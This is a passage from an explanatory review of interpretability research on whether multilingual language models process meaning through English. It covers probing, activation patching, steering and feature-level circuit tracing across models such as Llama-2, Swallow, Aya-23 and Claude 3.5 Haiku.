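If a latent-language reading reflects something about the model, it should change as the model learns. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 and Apertus, whose developers have published intermediate versions. They compared ten checkpoints of each, from about 210 billion training tokens to about four trillion. They called a pivot confident only if the wrong language had a probability of at least 0.6, so that small fluctuations in a mixed reading would not count.

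In OLMo-2, the Gaussian mixture separated the languages strongly from the earliest checkpoint, while the logit lens showed clear languages only after the first 20 to 30% of training. Confident pivots then became slightly more common under the logit lens but stayed rare under the mixture. More training on mostly English text was therefore accompanied by slightly more decoded English, even though the language clusters remained separate.

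Apertus changed abruptly between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through training, when both probes' predictions became much more certain in the late layers and dominance there reached about 0.9. In both models, most of the change was in the last quarter of the layers. The two probes rarely agreed on the top language at any stage, and they agreed least on Apertus.

Other changes mattered less. Science, humanities and social science questions gave similar curves for a given model and probe. Adding candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when more languages share the same total probability. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, had little systematic effect, although the researchers had expected it to push the readings toward English because its data are often less multilingual.

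These comparisons can't establish which probe is right. Most of the models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest Llama-2. The study also didn't intervene on the vectors.

### Descriptions written in English

Some newer methods describe a vector in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a vector, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

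Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for a site that hosts the tool, describe the result as reading a model's thoughts "in plain English". The tool's use of English is no evidence that the model works in English. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the first copy to write by giving it summaries from another Claude model, and the style of those summaries persisted in the finished tool. Having learned to describe vectors in English, it will do so for any vector, including one from the middle of a German poem.

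One of their checks supports this. They translated the descriptions into French and gave them to the second copy, which rebuilt the vectors almost as well as before. The useful information was therefore mostly in the meaning of the descriptions rather than their English wording.

The content of a description can still be evidence about language. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This suggests that the model represented the language early. The researchers later found that the error probably came from training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. However, the descriptions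 contained many false details, so a theme that recurs over many tokens is better evidence than a detail that appears once.

### Changing the training mix

If English appears in the middle layers because a model was trained mostly on English, models trained on different mixes of languages should give different results. In Bayazit and colleagues' translation tasks, where English was neither the source nor the target, Llama-2 gave English answers a fairly high probability through many layers. Aya-23 did this less, and Apertus did it least. In Apertus, the probability of answers in the target language also rose earlier.

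The order fits the training-mix explanation, but the three models also differ in many other ways. The researchers ranked models by their accuracy on multilingual exam questions, because developers don't always publish their training mixes. Llama-2-7B scored 27.7%, Aya-23-8B 40.1% and Apertus-8B 53.1%. These scores also depend on a model's general ability. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, scored 48.9% and so ranks as more multilingual than Aya-23-8B.

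Zhong and colleagues made a better comparison for Japanese. Their three models each had 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, and each language's share of the training data was public.

| Model | Training text | English | Japanese | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2,000 billion tokens | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Swallow | 100 billion tokens on top of Llama-2's | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, from scratch | 50% | 50% | 0% |

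They tested 166 words and phrases in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Many were longer than one token, so the researchers took the probability of the first token at a given layer, fed that token back into the model, and multiplied by the probability of the next token at the same layer. This gives a probability for the whole word or phrase, whereas the earlier method counted only its possible beginnings.

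When the answer was Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers still decoded as English, Swallow's as both English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's mostly as Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers showed almost no English when the model repeated a Japanese word or completed a Japanese description. The most likely tokens in the middle layers followed the same pattern when the models translated French *musique* into Japanese 音楽.

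Swallow is the most surprising of the three. Counting Llama-2's original training, its data included about 92 billion Japanese tokens and 1,800 billion English ones, so Japanese was less than 5% of the total. Yet Japanese still appeared in the middle layers. Either a modest amount of text in a language is enough to cause this, or the most recent training has an outsized influence. This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

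French and Chinese answers are a stronger test, because Japanese in the readout can't be an early sign of the answer. In LLM-jp's intermediate layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the answer was Chinese, and less probable when it was French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two main languages uses the one closer to the target language. In Swallow, both Japanese and English appeared for both targets, usually with more English. One Swallow result contradicts their conclusion, since in translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable when the target was French.

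For Chinese, part of the effect may come from the writing system. The researchers chose words whose Japanese and Chinese forms differ, but the two forms can still share characters. In their example, "principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, so the first character doesn't distinguish the languages.

They also asked the models, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year begins in. The answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and only its late layers favoured April. The wrong answer appeared at one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp. If this is English influence, it affects the content of the answer as well as its language. But September could also be the most common answer to such questions in the training text, and one example is weak evidence.

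### Other dominant languages

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2. It used the logit lens on 54 word-translation tasks in 13 languages, counting both the right answer and its synonyms. When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama-3.1 showed mostly English until Chinese appeared in the final layers.

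Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that Aya-23 draws on related languages rather than on English alone. But English was still the strongest language in its middle layers, and they acknowledge that some tokens probably count as both Chinese and Japanese. More generally, the language of a task's answer significantly affected the readings for 12 of the 13 languages, while the language of its question did so for seven. If the model worked purely through English, the answer's language should matter less until the late layers. But these figures combine all the layers, so they can't show when the effect begins.

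In the Chinese adaptation, Chinese was the leading language in most layers, even when the source word was English. This could mean that the model works through Chinese as Llama-2 seems to work through English, or only that it settles early on the target language, which was also Chinese. Translating from French into German would distinguish these explanations, because any Chinese in the middle layers would then have to come from training.

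Swallow comes close to that test. When it completed French descriptions with French words, Japanese had a noticeable probability in the middle layers, although the task contained no Japanese. A language other than English can therefore play the role English plays in Llama-2. This is evidence against English being intrinsically suited to the middle layers. It fits either a pivot language or a biased concept space, with the favoured language depending on the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form a shared middle-layer space however much English dominates the training data.

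None of these models was trained from scratch on mostly non-English text. Swallow and the Chinese model both began as Llama-2, and half of LLM-jp's training text was English. The results show that training on more Japanese or Chinese can change the readout, but they don't show what the middle layers of a model trained on very little English would look like.

The vocabularies changed along with the training text. Llama-2's has 32,000 tokens, Swallow's has 43,176 and LLM-jp's has 96,867, while the Chinese model's adds about 20,000 tokens to Llama-2's. Part of the change in the readouts may therefore come from the tokenizer. Applying the Gaussian mixture probe to Llama-2 and Swallow would show whether the vectors themselves had moved toward Japanese, because that probe doesn't depend on which words have their own tokens.

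## Changing the concept and the language separately

A logit lens can decode *flower* from a middle layer whether or not any later layer uses it. To test whether later layers use it, researchers change a vector as the model runs and observe how the output changes. They can replace the vector with one from another run (activation patching) or add a chosen direction to it (steering). Experiments of both kinds suggest that the language of a model's answer can change without the concept changing, and vice versa. They provide less evidence about whether the concept is an English one.

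### Copying a vector between runs

Activation patching takes two prompts. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt $S$ and saves the vector at position $s$ after layer $n$. During a second run, on a target prompt $T$, the researcher overwrites the vector at the corresponding position $t$ when the computation reaches the same layer:

$$v_{t,n}(T) \leftarrow v_{s,n}(S)$$

The remaining layers process the copied vector as if it had come from the target prompt. If the model gives a different answer, the vector contained something those layers use. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the vector contained nothing they use, because later layers may be able to get the same information from other positions.

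In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied this to word translation in the smallest Llama-2. A later version, *Separating Tongue from Thought*, added more models and a test with definitions. In one example, the model must translate *Buch* (book) from German into Italian in the source prompt, and *citron* (lemon) from French into Chinese in the target prompt. Each prompt begins with five solved examples. The researchers copied the vector at the very end of the prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

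| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | nothing |
| 12–16 | *limone* (lemon, in Italian) | the language |
| 17–31 | *libro* (book, in Italian) | the language and the concept |

By about layer 12, the vector at the end of the prompt evidently specifies the output language. The model doesn't bring the concept to that position from the word to be translated until about layer 16. Copying the vector at a layer between these two therefore changes the output language from Chinese to Italian, but the model still gets the concept of a lemon from *citron*.

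The table lacks one combination, the book in Chinese. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues copied vectors at the word itself, from the last token of *Buch* to the last token of *citron*. They overwrote that position at a starting layer and every later layer, because the concept passes from the word to the end of the prompt over several layers. With any starting layer up to 15, the model answered 书 (book) with very high probability. With later starting layers, it answered "lemon" again, because that concept had already reached the end of the prompt.

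The model can thus translate a vector made from a German word as part of a French-to-Chinese task. This would be surprising if it processed each language largely separately. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and the largest Llama-2, although the choices of language and concept overlapped more in the first three. The order of these choices also seems to depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts, which found that the concept came first.

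### What an average over five languages can show

These results could also be explained by a concept that is tied to its input language. The late layers might receive a specifically German *Buch* and have a circuit that translates German into Chinese. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for *book* from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages, and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

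Averaging the five vectors gave 书 a higher probability than using a single source prompt. If each vector had been specific to its language, the average should have been incoherent. Averaging over five different sets of solved examples, all German to Italian, brought no such gain, so the gain came from mixing languages. The researchers compare this to a majority vote, in which the other languages correct for one where the model represents the word poorly. They found the same improvement in all the other models they tested.

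We would expect the same result if the model used English as a pivot. Suppose it turns *Buch*, *boek*, 书, *libro* and *книга* into the English word *book*. Averaging would preserve that word just as it would preserve a language-neutral concept, and would partly cancel errors in reading the five words. The model would then translate *book* into 书 as it normally would. The source prompts contained no English, but a model that pivots would supply it itself. The test is therefore evidence against concepts tied to the input language, but not against a pivot or an English-biased concept space.

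Ambiguous English words could separate these possibilities. German *Fledermaus* means only the animal, but English *bat* can also mean a piece of sports equipment. If the vector for *Fledermaus* held the English word, putting it into a French-to-Chinese prompt should sometimes produce the Chinese word for the sports bat. Concepts without an English word, such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, would also help. Dumas and colleagues give this example but say they did not study such words. Their test words came from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, all of which have English words.

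A further experiment shows that the averaged vector is useful for more than translation. The researchers put it into a prompt that gave words with their definitions and had the model write the next definition. Judged by similarity to dictionary definitions, the model's definitions in English, Chinese and French were about as good as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly better. The averaged vector therefore contains enough of the word's meaning for the model to define it, although an English word would too.

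The main averaging test has a small flaw, because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *When Meanings Meet* by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the sources. For translation from French into English, for example, this left 42 language pairs to average. They used 398 nouns that people had translated into all the languages, and counted an answer as right only if the whole word was right. Their model was EuroLLM-1.7B, for which they had 26 checkpoints from training.

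For most target languages, the model translated the averaged concepts at least as accurately as it translated ordinary words, even at early checkpoints. But the researchers read the answers by hand and concluded that some apparent gains weren't better translation. Without patching, the model often copied French *coin* (corner) into English, where it means something else. Patching in a concept from other languages can prevent this mistake. It can also settle which sense of an ambiguous word the model translates, as with *femme*, which means both *woman* and *wife*. The "majority vote" may therefore work partly because it removes the spelling and the ambiguity of a single input word.

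### A default language or a requested one?

Qian and Scherrer, whose patching experiments located a switch to English one layer before the content, worked with whole sentences. They paired a successful run with a failing run on the same sentence across 22 pairs of translation directions, such as Hindi into English (successful) and Kashmiri into Chinese (failing). The two directions had the same target language in seven pairs, the same source language but different targets in nine, and different sources and targets in six.

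The prompt ended with the name of the requested language and a colon. In the failing run, the researchers replaced the vector at that colon, at one layer and only while the model chose its first token. They compared four replacements, or donors, to test whether an effect depended on the content of the sentence. The table gives the results for the six pairs in which the prompt requested another language in the failing run and English in the successful run. Gains are in points of chrF++, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference, here the English one.

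| Donor | How the researchers made it | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | vector from the successful run on the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | vector from the successful run on a different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | average vector of all successful runs | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | average of the successful runs minus average of the failing runs, added to the existing vector | 6.7 | 29.4 |

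All four donors worked about equally well at layer 16 of Gemma-3-4B, so the effect didn't depend on the sentence. In these six pairs, between 68% and 94% of the outputs switched to English.

To isolate content, Qian and Scherrer used the seven pairs with a shared target language, where there was no language to switch. At layer 17 the matched donor improved the translations by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor made them worse by 2.35. The result was clearer on a reading test, which used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, for nine pairs of languages. Accuracy was 22% when the matched donor was copied at layer 16 and 71% when it was copied at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

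When the donor prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch happened less often and mostly at layers 22 to 24. Patching changed Khmer output to Chinese in at most 44% of cases, Norwegian (Nynorsk) to Swedish in 12% and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. The researchers conclude that the model starts with English as the default, then determines the content, and selects the specific target language last.

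But the donor prompt had asked for English in all six pairs that produced the switch to English, and in ten of the 22 pairs overall, so the switch may reflect that request instead of a default to English.

The difference donor makes this problem more serious. If every run held the same English default at layer 16, the failing run would already have it, and subtracting one average from the other would remove it. But adding the difference still produced English. The effective direction must therefore be something that prompts asking for English have and prompts asking for other languages lack, which looks more like a request for English than a default.

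The difference in timing is better evidence that English is special. A request for English takes effect at layer 16, while a request for Russian or Swedish has little effect through the same position until much later. But Qian and Scherrer describe the languages that take effect early as a group that includes English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. One donor in the 15 pairs with different targets asked for German, which appears to belong to that group.

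They also applied the logit lens to prompts for translating English into Nynorsk. The probability of English function words, such as articles and prepositions, was about 1% at layer 16, rose to 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by the last layer. Since the output was supposed to be in Nynorsk, this resembles a default to English. But the English source sentence could have had the same effect. Translating from German into Nynorsk would be a better test.

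Even if the model did default to English as its output language, this would not show that the content is in English. In the reading test, the content that arrived at layer 17 only had to identify one of four letters, so its language is unknown. In the translation test, the matched donor helped because it came from the right sentence, and it would have helped whether it held English words or language-neutral concepts.

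Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two other models:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same in all three, but the last column is the least certain because it comes from the pairs with closely related target languages, in which patching rarely changed the language. At layer 24 of Gemma, the matched donor switched only 6 to 7% of outputs, compared with 0 to 3% without a patch. In Llama, the switch to English also built up gradually over layers 10 to 13.

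The late layers found for specific languages seem to conflict with the Llama-2 experiments, where Italian replaced Chinese from layer 12. The length of the answers may partly explain this. Dumas and colleagues measured only the start of a single word. Qian and Scherrer changed one vector at the first step and then had the model write a whole sentence, while the prompt still specified the original language. They point out that their method shows what information is available at that position, not where the model computes it. All three models are also fairly small and had no instruction tuning.

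*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports patching experiments on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. In Llama-3 and Aya Expanse, English had an unusually weak influence both as the original output language and as the one copied in. The paper suggests that these models may represent meaning more neutrally in English, which would leave less for a patch to change. This explanation is speculative, but it would make English unusual without requiring the models to translate from it.

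### Capital cities in two languages

Schut and colleagues used interventions to study facts as well as their language. They gave models prompts such as *The capital of Canada is*, along with translations, and applied a method called causal tracing. It has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the vectors for *Canada* at the bottom of the model, until it no longer answers *Ottawa*.
2. Run the model again with the same noise, but restore the original vector at one position and one layer.
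3. Measure how much of the probability of *Ottawa* comes back.

If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, the importance of position $j$ at layer $n$ is

$$p(\text{Ottawa} \mid \text{vector } j,n \text{ restored}) - p(\text{Ottawa} \mid \text{noise only})$$

In all four models, the important vectors were in similar layers whatever the language of the prompt. One group was at the name of the country in the middle layers, and another appeared later, probably where the model retrieves the capital. This fits a shared store of facts, but a model could also keep a separate copy for each language in the same layers, so similar locations don't imply similar vectors.

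The researchers therefore mixed the vectors. They took the hidden states for a Dutch and an English version of the same question and combined them in varying proportions:

$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

If both consist of the same fact plus a language part, every mixture should contain the whole fact, and only the language should vary. Accuracy for the mixtures generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages. This supports a shared representation of the fact, much as the averaging test does for nouns.

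When a mixture included English, all four models tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models work in an English-centred space. This result is better evidence for an English default than the result from an English donor alone, because the mixture pulls toward two languages at once. But the preference still concerns the language of the answer, and it isn't limited to English. Gemma-2 favoured English most, then German, French and Dutch. A general preference for languages with more training text would explain this order without assuming any English content.

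### Steering with English vectors

In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the model's vectors while it writes. Schut and colleagues give the example of a direction for *love*, computed as the difference between the vectors for *love* and *hate*:

$$d_n = h_n(\text{love}) - h_n(\text{hate}), \qquad v_{t,n} \leftarrow v_{t,n} + \gamma\, d_n$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two texts share, such as grammar and language, and leave the difference in topic.

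A direction can also represent a language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes a vector $r_\ell$ for each language without defining it relative to English or any other fixed language. To steer from one language to another, it scales $r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}$ to length one and adds a multiple of the result. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of steering in 32 languages, directions computed as differences between averages scored over 90% for 19 of them on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Given a Russian prompt with an instruction to respond in English, the model answered in Russian, but steering made it answer in English. Steering can thus change the output language fairly easily.

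Schut and colleagues tested whether it matters which language a topic direction comes from. They used 72 target words, such as *animal*, with ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in five languages. For the French prompt *Il a vu un* ("he saw a"), they could add a direction for *animal* computed from French, English, German, Dutch or Mandarin sentences. They also added a direction for the desired output language. Steering counted as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and didn't degenerate into repetition or nonsense.

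English directions generally worked best, even better than directions from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if models used a universal concept space, directions from all languages should work equally well, so the advantage of English supports the view that models select these words in English. They add that Wu and colleagues found that English directions worked about as well as those from the target language, or slightly better.

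The argument assumes that the researchers measured the direction equally well in each language, but there are reasons to doubt this. In Llama-3.1's vocabulary, 55 of the 75 English word forms in the test were single tokens, but only 17 of the 64 German ones were. Splitting a word into several tokens spreads its meaning over several positions, which can make its direction harder to measure. The model was also trained on more English, so it may represent the topic more consistently in English sentences.

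A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the direction from language $\ell$ is the same true direction $c$ plus a measurement error:

$$d_\ell = c + e_\ell$$

Let the errors be at right angles to $c$ and to each other. If two languages have errors of the same size, the cosine between their directions is

$$\cos(d_1, d_2) = \frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + |e|^2}$$

Schut and colleagues found cosines of about 0.8 between topic directions from different languages. In this calculation, errors half as long as $c$ would produce that value even if the languages shared the direction completely, because each measured direction would have a cosine of 0.89 with the true one. If the English error were only a quarter as long as $c$, the English direction would have a cosine of 0.97 with the true one and would steer better in every language, even if the model did not work in English.

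The difference between the topic directions isn't all noise, though, because adding a language direction made them more similar. If a vector were exactly the sum of a concept part and a language part, subtracting *hate* from *love* within German would remove everything German, but some of it apparently remains. Schut and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence for their claim that the space isn't perfectly universal than for their claim that it is English.

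Other details of the test could favour English. The researchers tried every fifth layer and reported results for the best ones. English directions were the least sensitive to the choice of layer, which could be because they are cleaner or because the model works in English over many layers. Some target words, such as *taxi* and *film*, have the same spelling in English, French and Dutch. If an English direction makes the model write one of these words in English, that could count as a success in French or Dutch. This can't explain any advantage English directions have in Mandarin, where no spellings match.

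Averaging directions from several languages would help to show whether English directions steer better because they contain less error or because the model selects words in English. With the invented errors above, an average over German, French, Dutch and Mandarin would have half the error of each single direction, and would steer as well as the English one if error were the only difference. If the model selected words in English, the average should still steer worse than the English direction. The published comparison used directions from one language at a time.

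Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested averages for a different property, figurative language. They computed directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm by comparing figurative sentences with plain image captions in six languages. They then asked four models to continue a plain caption and had another model judge whether the result was figurative. Directions from other languages raised the share of figurative outputs from 12.1% to 20.4% over 408 comparisons. An average of the other languages' directions worked as well as the target language's own direction, or better. The target language's direction worked less well after they removed its overlap with that average.

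English directions had no general advantage when the models wrote English:

| Model | No steering | English direction | Directions from other languages, used one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.6% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 19.8% | 21.7% | 22.5% |

In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the share of figurative text in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, while German directions raised it by 6.7. Qwen3-8B is unlikely to think in Bengali, and steering hardly affected it when it wrote in Bengali. A language's directions can therefore be effective for reasons unrelated to the language the model works in. The Bengali directions may have worked better because the Bengali examples differed more from the captions than the German ones did.

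These results concern figurative style rather than topic words, so they don't refute Schut and colleagues' explanation of their own results. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested 11 languages and found that directions from an English word list and from a multilingual one both shifted the sentiment of generated text. English directions clearly carry over to other languages, but testing whether they have an advantage that isn't due to better measurement would require repeating the topic-word experiment with averaged directions and with words that are single tokens in every language.

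## Features and circuits shared between languages

Patching replaces a whole vector, so it doesn't show which parts later layers use. To find out, researchers also split vectors into features, directions that each respond to one interpretable thing, and trace how these affect one another. They find many features that respond to the same concept in several languages. In at least one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of these features connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages.

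### Splitting a vector into features

A single neuron in a language model often has no clear meaning. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

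A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It learns a long list of directions $v_i$, the features, and rewrites each vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum misses. Training keeps $\epsilon$ small and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. With only a few features active at a time, each tends to represent something specific, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature responds to plural nouns in German, Turkish and Arabic, the model represents plurals in those languages partly in the same way.

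### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and of Aya-23-8B. Using annotated sentences in Aya's 23 languages, they trained a separate classifier for each language and grammatical concept, such as French gender or German number, to detect the concept in the model's vectors. They estimated how much each feature contributed to each classifier's decisions and kept the 32 most influential.

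For the same concept, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. Overlap here is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 32 with a 50% overlap share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. With few exceptions, the overlap was about the same in Llama-3 as in Aya-23, so sharing doesn't seem to require a more even mix of languages in the training data.

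The classifiers also depended on the shared features. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the classifiers' average performance on Llama-3 fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

To test whether the features also affect what a model writes, Brinkmann and colleagues fixed one feature at a high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended grammatical property of the translated sentence, such as its tense or number, and rarely changed others. But it didn't work reliably for every concept, and it usually required values outside the feature's natural range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

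The gender feature is difficult to explain with an English pivot. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a model that turned French sentences into English words would lose the gender of most nouns. However, the feature could partly be detecting the sex of people in the text, which English pronouns also mark. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the models' common language may consist of concepts rather than English words, but expect these concepts to be biased toward the way English handles them.

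The researchers trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, which could affect this result because the autoencoders may have missed some features for grammar that English lacks. But the researchers found that the autoencoders also reconstructed vectors from other languages well, which makes a large omission less likely.

### From features to attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for tracing the steps in between. It builds on the fact that a transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The method replaces the MLPs with something easier to interpret:

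1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it consists of features of which only a few are active at a time, but it learns to imitate the MLPs' outputs instead of rewriting a vector. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output at that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. In tests on an 18-layer model, this replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test set left out easy prompts and those the original got wrong.
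3. Choose a prompt and correct the replacement model for it. The researchers add *error nodes*, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs, and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The output on this prompt now matches the original exactly.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least for the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

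In step 4, the contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The sum of all contributions to $t$ determines whether $t$ becomes active.

The resulting *attribution graph* can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, but the original model may reach the same answer in another way. They therefore test the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

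### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Its case studies include how the model plans rhymes and how it responds to the prompt about the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese.

The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and opposites, which responded to text in many languages, activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the prompt's language from cues such as the opening quotation mark. Together, these features produced the word for *big* in the right language.

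Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The model therefore didn't depend on the shared features equally in each language.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time in the original model:

| Part | Position and depth | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
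| Operation | end of the prompt, middle layers | features for opposites replaced by features for synonyms | a synonym of *small* in the prompt's language |
| Concept | the word for *small*, early layers | features for size replaced by features for heat | an opposite of *hot* in the prompt's language |
| Language | end of the prompt, first few layers | features for one language replaced by those for another | the opposite of *small* in the new language |

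The replacement features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be raised to six times their activity in the original prompt, an unnaturally high level. However, the change began to take effect at about four times the original activity in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share the mechanism.

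These swaps support Dumas and colleagues' finding, from patching whole vectors, that concept and language are separate, and they show that the operation can also be changed separately. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes a similar separation in models that unexpectedly switch language mid-answer. It identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language, and finds that they interact with a separate process that represents meaning.

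As with the averaged vectors, an English pivot could produce the same results. However, while many early features seemed to respond only to the words *small* and *hot*, the ones with the most influence on the answer appeared to represent size and temperature, which is some evidence that the model works with concepts rather than English words.

### Overlap by layer and model size

One pair of opposites can't show how common shared features are. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they recorded the set of features that became active anywhere in the paragraph and calculated the overlap:

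$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

If a paragraph activates 400 features in English and 350 in French, with 250 in common, the two versions activate 500 distinct features, so the overlap is 50%. Some features, such as those for commas, would be active on almost any text, so the researchers compared each result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

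Translations of the same text shared few features in the first and last layers and more in the middle. This is consistent with a model that reads and writes in particular languages but does much of its processing in a shared form. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

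The improvement was especially clear for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which don't share a script, so it's unlikely to come mainly from similar spelling. But the comparison involves only two models, and each has its own transcoder, which also affects the measurement. For example, a transcoder can divide one concept among several features, which would make two languages appear to share less than they do. Claude's translations may also follow the original more closely than a human translator's would, which would make the languages appear to share more than they do.

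The overlap doesn't show whether the shared features are closer to English, and a pivot would produce it too.

### English as the default output

Connections from features to output words give more direct evidence about English. Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on English *big* and *large* than on their equivalents in other languages. Words in other languages depended more on additional features that each promote a particular word in one language.

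The language cues also worked differently in English. Features for an English quotation mark had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote *large*. They acted mostly by suppressing features that would have made *large* less likely. One of the suppressed features promotes words for *large* in Romance languages such as French and demotes those in other languages, especially English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output.

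An example with invented numbers shows how the two can go together. Suppose that one feature represents largeness, whatever the language of the prompt, and another favours French output:

| Active features | Score for *big* | Score for *grand* |
|---|---|---|
| Largeness | 4 | 2 |
| Largeness and French output | 2 | 5 |

With only the largeness feature active, *big* scores higher than *grand*. At full strength, the French feature adds 3 to the score of *grand* and subtracts 2 from that of *big*, so the model answers in French. If the language is unclear and the French feature is active at only 40% of its strength, the two words tie at 3.2. An English quotation mark that switches off the French feature then puts *big* ahead, although the mark adds nothing directly to that word's score.

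A feature connects directly to output words through the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens also uses. So the stronger connections to English are much the same bias that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2, here seen in single features.

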